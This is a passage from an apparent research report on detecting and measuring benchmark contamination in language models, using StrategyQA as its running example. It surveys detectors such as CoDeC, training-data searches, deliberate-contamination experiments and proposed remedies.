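The gap formula predicts this. Remembering an answer helps only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, and it gets few wrong when it writes out its steps. If the model remembers 26% of the answers, the gap is 18 points when it can solve 31% of new questions but only 1 point when it can solve 96%. Suppressing the steps makes the memorised answers visible because the model then gets more of the other questions wrong.

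Extensive contamination can therefore inflate a score only slightly. A model that solves 96% of new problems can do school mathematics, even if it has also memorised the benchmark. Testing a model without written steps can help show whether it has seen a benchmark, but testing it on changed questions with written steps is a better measure of what it can do.

### Asking whether examples help or hurt

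Another kind of detector does not use answers. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compare a mathematician who has practised on every past olympiad problem with one who has seen none. Seeing past problems during the competition would help the second much more.

Their method, CoDeC, applies this idea to a model's predictions of text:

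1. Take an item from the dataset and record the average log-probability the model gives to its tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat for every item. The score is the percentage of items for which the extra example lowered the model's confidence.

An example usually helps when the dataset is new to the model, because it shows the format and vocabulary. It adds little when the model has trained on the dataset, and may disrupt what the model has memorised.

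Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. When they paired a dataset the model had trained on with one it had not, CoDeC gave the first a higher score 99.9% of the time. Three older methods did so between 76% and 90% of the time. They treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning that the model may have trained on the dataset. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they resemble the training data or because their items are so varied that seeing one barely helps the model predict the next. An untrained model scores about 50% on any dataset. For scores in this middle range, they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

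Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, did this, using Pythia-1.4B as a reference because its training data predates both mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | ProofWriter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8 | 78.1 | 31.1 |

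Every newer model scores higher than Pythia on both mathematics sets, and Falcon3 stands out on all three datasets. None reaches 80%. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that models can solve much of their MATH test set by recall, but Qwen3-4B's 45.9% is within the range that unseen datasets can reach. CoDeC doesn't measure whether a model knows any answers, so its score isn't the share of questions the model remembers. Their version of GSM8K has about 7,000 problems, so it must be mostly training questions, which developers may legitimately train on.

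Every model had a CoDeC score of 0.0% on a version of GSM8K rewritten with new meanings for plus, minus, times and divide. The rewritten problems were new, but CoDeC scores also fall when items share an unfamiliar format, because one example then makes the next much easier to predict.

### How reliable the detectors are

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried CoDeC and two other detectors on 25 models and found that only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one test, the detectors had to distinguish text the Pythia models had trained on from held-out text of the same kind. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases as training text, so it was right in half.

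CoDeC did no better on GSM8K. OLMo 2's training data included GSM8K's training questions but not its test questions. CoDeC missed the training questions for two of three model sizes and flagged the test questions for two of three, with the third uncertain. The 99.9% figure comes from comparing datasets of different kinds, so these results don't contradict it. CoDeC seems to recognise a familiar kind of text rather than the particular items a model has seen. Zawalski and colleagues' own experiments support this, since training a model on some questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, also raised its score on questions it had not seen.

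The second detector compares the suspect questions with questions the model was definitely not trained on. It was right in all six GSM8K cases, but it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had been trained on two other benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that these false positives arose because the training and test questions of those benchmarks differ in style or difficulty. The third detector generates its own comparison text and needs far more data than a benchmark contains. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't replace open records of training data.

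Other detectors react only to heavy exposure. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) examined one that looks for unusually uniform responses. On a small model trained on GSM8K items, the detector was right 50% of the time at the lightest contamination level, which is no better than chance, and 92% at the heaviest. Measuring how well the model predicted the text was right 75% of the time at the lightest level. But that kind of measure has trouble with reworded questions, and *EvalSafetyGap* finds no single method that covers every kind of contamination.

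Later training can also make contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that detection scores fell after reinforcement learning, while the inflated benchmark scores remained.

Detecting seen datasets is also harder with the strongest models. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted CoDeC's idea to models that reveal only their output. The test records whether an added example changes the model's next token from wrong to right or the reverse. On 11 older open models, it ranked seen datasets above unseen ones about 95% of the time. On two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, datasets that the models had probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. The test did not work on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because they replied as an assistant instead of continuing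 the text. Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal to strong models predicting so much ordinary text correctly that an example seldom changes anything.

A negative result therefore means little unless the tester knows how much contamination the test could have detected. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of seen items that a test would detect 80% of the time:

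smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486/(d × √n),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With StrategyQA's 490 test questions and d = 0.5, the result is about 22%, so the test would often miss a leak of 100 questions. The formula is only a rough guide. The sample sizes that Shihab and colleagues derived from it proved unreliable in all nine of their direct trials, and they now recommend simulating the test beforehand.

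### What would carry over to yes/no questions

Most StrategyQA questions contain no number to change, and when they do, changing it often leaves the answer the same. The question about peas in a pod is whether there are enough of them to serve as the commas in a billion. A billion has three commas and a trillion has four, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the answer. In GSM8K almost any new number gives a new answer, but in a yes/no comparison the answer changes only if the new number crosses a threshold. Otherwise, a model that has memorised the old answer will still be right.

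Suppressing written steps would help much less, too. It works in mathematics because accuracy on new questions collapses without them, but GPT-4o answers StrategyQA questions about as well without steps as with them. If GPT-4o had memorised a fifth of the items, then by the gap formula its direct score of 85.5% would fall only to about 82% on equally hard new questions, a difference of barely two standard errors with 490 pairs. Even a model that could only guess on new questions would get half of them right, so its gap would be half the share of items it had memorised.

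CoDeC avoids the guessing problem because it doesn't use answers. But it skips the first ten tokens of each item, and "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is shorter than that. A tester would have to include the facts and steps from StrategyQA's public training file, and would then be measuring how familiar the model is with that file.

The best option is probably a set of matched questions whose answers differ. StrategyQA's question about the pear could have these versions:

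| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Would a pear sink in water? | No |
| Reworded | If you dropped a pear into a pond, would it go to the bottom? | No |
| Changed | Would a grape sink in water? | Yes |

Both questions require the same steps, but a grape is slightly denser than water. The changed question relies on a true fact, unlike the altered facts that Sonkar and Baraniuk used, so a model has no reason to reject it.

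A model that gets the first two right and the third wrong may have memorised the pear question, but it may also associate fruit with floating or not know how dense a grape is. To tell these explanations apart, the tester would need a second group of pairs, written in the same way, in which neither question has been published. Association and missing knowledge should lower accuracy on the changed questions about equally in both groups. If accuracy falls further in the published group, the most likely reason is that the model memorised the original questions. The unpublished group serves the same purpose as GSM1k did for Lan and colleagues, but lucky guesses add noise to every comparison, so detecting a modest effect would take many hundreds of pairs.

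## How test questions get into training data and how much they raise scores

Training data taken from a large part of the web may include StrategyQA. The training file is public, and the Allen Institute for AI's web page prints four questions with their answers and short explanations, including "Can a honey bee sting a human more than once?" (no). The test answers are not public, so researchers often test models on the training questions, as Liang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did.

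If a developer has trained a model on those questions, the resulting score is contaminated even though the developer did nothing wrong.

StrategyQA is also a task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. HyperAI's page of published scores, *Logical Reasoning On Big Bench Strategyqa*, lists four results, from 61.0% for Google's Gopher to 73.9% for the largest PaLM. BIG-bench's files are meant to contain a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find documents that contain it and leave them out of training.

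According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, several models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can nevertheless write out the code. Google chooses not to use the code to filter training data. In a comment on the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini says Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead, which also catches copies without the code. A model that can write out the code was trained on text containing it, but that text could be a blog post or another benchmark, so this doesn't show that the model was trained on StrategyQA.

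Another likely source is collections for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Google's Flan collection probably includes StrategyQA among its examples of step-by-step reasoning.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how much of StrategyQA is in a current model's training data. The closest work is *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024), which searched the fine-tuning data of two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, and found no StrategyQA items. Li and Flanigan also asked models to write out training examples for 16 tasks. None of the six models trained to follow instructions produced any for StrategyQA, although GPT-3.5 produced some for all nine tasks published before 2021. They warn that such searches miss a lot, for example when the training data has a different format. Given how widely the questions have spread, most current models have probably trained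 on some of them.

### Searching the training data

A tester with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A question of L words has L − n + 1 runs, and the tester flags the question if any of them also occurs in the training text.

Some StrategyQA-style questions are too short to be found by searching training data for matching runs of 13 words, a common length since OpenAI's check of GPT-3. "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" has 11 words, so a search for ten-word runs could find it, but "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has only five. To find questions this short, a tester would have to include their answers and supporting facts in the search or accept shorter runs, which also occur in unrelated text.

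The method misses reworded questions. For example, "Does sunlight reach the bottom of the Black Sea?" means the same as the original question, but the longest sequence of words they share is "of the Black Sea".

Matching can also flag text that doesn't reveal answers. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of four training corpora for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The exceptions were BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ (a set of science questions), whose matches came from passages, not answers. A search for StrategyQA's supporting paragraphs would have the same problem, since they come from Wikipedia. But *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which compared 44,000 benchmark questions with 100 billion tokens of web text, found near-verbatim copies of some questions, mostly from BoolQ,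 MMLU and ARC-Easy. Most of the questions had no significant overlap.

When training text has been reworded, a low match rate is even weaker evidence that it contains no test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched web text that language models had rewritten and found 10-grams from its benchmarks in at most 0.057% of documents. The search could have missed other test questions because the models had reworded them.

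Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They turned the test questions and texts from the public training data of the model Olmo 3 into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then judged samples of the closest matches. The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pre-training data.

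*Soft contamination* found texts in Olmo 3's training data that were equivalent in meaning to 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark. It also found exact copies of half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, although Olmo 3's developers used ZebraLogic as a test and had tried to remove test questions from the data. A later version of the study's abstract gives 76% for CodeForces and 100% for MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks. Many people write similar beginners' tasks, so an equivalent text need not come from the benchmark, but it may have the same effect on a model's score as a leaked question.

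### Comparing scores by date

Training data can't contain a benchmark released after the data was collected. Li and Flanigan used this to look for contamination in 12 models, most of whose training data was not public. For each model, they compared how often it beat the majority baseline on datasets released before its training data ended and on datasets released later. Geva and colleagues released StrategyQA in January 2021, so it could not have been in the training data of the original GPT-3, which ended in October 2019, but it could have been in LLaMA's, which ran to August 2022.

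Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, and rarely by a statistically significant margin on datasets they could not have seen. Newer datasets might be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. On the remaining datasets, the accuracy of smaller models fine-tuned for each task showed no relation to release date (R² = 0.001).

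The comparison still doesn't show whether a model remembers particular questions. The older datasets mostly cover standard tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and a model may have learned these tasks from similar material. Li and Flanigan count any training examples for a task as "task contamination", which is broader than having seen the test questions. The comparison also included only three to seven newer datasets per model.

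StrategyQA shows how hard it is to interpret a gain. Vicuna, which was built on LLaMA, had 33 examples of RTE, an inference task, in its training data and scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE. It also scored 10.3 points higher on StrategyQA, although the search found no StrategyQA examples in its training data. Either the search missed some, or Vicuna's other training raised its StrategyQA score by about as much.

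### Adding test questions to training on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of test questions in training data directly by training otherwise similar models with and without them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this with MATH's 5,000 test problems in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set to the training text.

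The models solved almost no problems with between zero and ten copies, but their scores jumped to near the maximum at about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak is likely to add. When the researchers changed the wording or the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of the problems, so the gains came entirely from memorization.

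Even one copy of the test set in the training data made most models much better at predicting its text. A detector based on text probabilities can therefore find a leak that has not changed the score.

Long solutions also limited the gains. A model that has memorised a solution must reproduce many tokens in a row, and one wrong token can spoil the rest. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, from 0 to 1, heavily contaminated models' scores fell by a factor of up to 40. A StrategyQA answer is a single word, so a model reciting it has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

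In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested larger models on questions they could not answer by reasoning. Each of 2,048 programming tasks came with a code and four possible values, one of which Singh had assigned to the code as correct. Singh trained two adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, each on the correct values for a different half of the tasks. The training repeated each value 32 times in each of two formats. Every task could then be tested with one adapter that had been trained on its correct value and one that had not.

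Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions mixed with real benchmark questions, each repeated up to five times. The table gives their results for three repetitions on MMLU:

| Study | Model and questions | Without exposure (%) | With exposure (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on reworded questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Mistral 7B, database tasks | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
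| | Mistral 7B, Python tasks | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| | Gemma 4 31B, database tasks | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| | Gemma 4 31B, Python tasks | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Chai and colleagues | Mistral 7B, MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| | Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0 | 90.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 57.6 | 92.1 | 34.5 | 33.6 |

By the gap formula from the mathematics tests, Singh's models remembered only about 4% to 14% of the values. Three repetitions had a much larger effect in the other experiment, so the number of repetitions alone is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. Arbitrary values are harder to remember than answers to questions about familiar subjects. Singh also ran the adapters at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably weakened the effect.

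In both experiments, most or all of the gain survived rewording, whereas in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment it disappeared. Their models were much smaller and had to reproduce whole solutions. A model answering a StrategyQA question only has to connect Aristotle and the laptop with "no", so its gain would probably survive rewording too.

Exposure can also raise scores on questions that the model has not seen. After training on some MMLU questions, Llama 3 scored 66.9% on others, compared with 54.9% for the clean model. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, its score on unseen questions rose from 45.2% to 92.8%, perhaps because the correct options share a pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's questions. On some benchmarks, its scores rose by about 20% on both halves, but it usually did no better on related benchmarks.

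Comparing scores on the old questions with scores on a matched fresh set can underestimate the effect of exposure. If training on the old questions also helps with new ones of the same kind, both scores rise and the gap between them stays small. Similarly, a model trained on StrategyQA's public questions might do better on the 490 test questions without having seen any of them.

### Base models that write out the test

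*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaks in four base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models often continue with more questions in the same format. Some of the questions these four wrote matched test questions that were not in the prompt.

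The paper counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the recorded answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. In one case, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a programming test, and then wrote out the next four problems in order with their solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

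The researchers then recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks, giving it no credit for leaked items:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | OpenBookQA leaked (%) | GSM8K leaked (%) | Average score | Average without credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
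| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, and Hy3 moved from third to first. The leak is hard to dispute, because a model could hardly produce so many complete questions in order by chance. Reproducing items is weaker evidence of a leak for WinoGrande, whose paired sentences differ by one word. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of its items, but a model with one sentence of a pair in its prompt can easily guess the other.

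The adjusted score counts every leaked item as wrong, including those the model could have solved anyway, so it does not estimate what the model could do without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only the 19.9% of items that it had not reproduced could earn credit. It answered about 86% (17.2/19.9) of those items correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. By the same calculation, it answered about 97% of the remaining OpenBookQA items correctly.

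ERNIE may be good at these questions, or it may have memorised items that it did not write out. Testing it on GSM1k, or on the same questions with different numbers, would help to tell which. Likewise, a result of 0% doesn't prove that a model never saw a benchmark.

StrategyQA was not among the 20 benchmarks, but anyone could run the same test with its public training file. The answers are only yes or no, so the evidence would have to come from the wording of the questions.

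### Remedies and their costs

StrategyQA was released without its test answers, so a model can't copy them from the public file, but anyone can work them out from the questions and post them. A benchmark can also leak when models are tested on it before publication. GPT-3 models were tested on FOMC, a dataset of central bank statements, before its release, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI may have trained on the data submitted in those tests.

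Keeping the whole test private and having a trusted organisation run it gives more protection. But Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) that this makes independent checks harder. Withholding only the answers to StrategyQA was inconvenient enough that many researchers used the public questions instead.

New questions avoid this problem, at least until developers train on them. StrategyQA's makers paid $4 for a full entry, so replacing the 490 test questions at that rate would cost about $2,000, plus the cost of questions that fail the filter. The bigger drawback is that results from different years would no longer come from the same test, so if a model scores 3 points higher on the new set, the questions may just be easier.

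Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that lets a model answer them but not be trained on them. When a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. With these and one more internal state for the last token, it can start writing its answer without the original words, but training on a question requires those words. A benchmark could therefore publish the stored results for each question instead of its words, along with the answer in plain text.

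The stored results work only with the model that produced them, so testers would have to translate them for every other model. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that this is feasible because different models develop similar internal representations, but translation errors could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. Someone might also recover the questions by loading the stored results into the original model and asking it to repeat its prompt. Outsiders could read only a sample of the questions, so doubtful answers, like some of StrategyQA's, would be harder to find.

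Another option is to keep the leaked benchmark and correct the model's behaviour during the test. Chai and colleagues slightly alter the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. A second network learns which changes bring the model's answers closer to those of a cleaner reference, usually the same model before fine-tuning. They compared this method with four others on the models they had contaminated. The middle columns show Llama 3's MMLU score after three repetitions. An ideal correction would match the clean model's scores of 57.6% on the original questions and 56.5% on the reworded ones. The last column shows how much each method lowered accuracy on a benchmark that had not leaked, across three models.

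| Method | Original questions (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Loss on clean benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.1 | 90.1 | – |
| Rewriting the question | 88.6 | 84.4 | 0 to 1.6 |
| Sampling many answers and adjusting for memorised ones | 86.4 | 84.2 | 1.2 to 11.0 |
| Bypassing attention, which combines information across tokens | 70.1 | 68.0 | 5.7 to 23.8 |
| Changing the activity of selected neurons | 69.0 | 68.2 | 5.7 to 25.6 |
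| Altering the prompt's internal numbers (Chai and colleagues) | 74.1 | 53.7 | 0.9 to 4.1 |

Rewriting the question has little effect, good or bad, as one would expect if memorization persists after rewording. Stronger corrections can lower scores too far. Changing selected neurons lowered Qwen2.5's score on leaked MMLU questions to 41.6%, well below the clean model's 67.0%.

Chai and colleagues' method has the best balance overall, but it left Llama 3's score on the original questions 16.5 points too high. It also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Because it pulls the model's answers towards those of an earlier version, it might remove real improvements along with the memorised answers.

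None of these remedies stops a model from answering from general knowledge. A model can still answer no to a new, private question such as "Could Mozart have heard a saxophone?", either by comparing remembered dates or by association.
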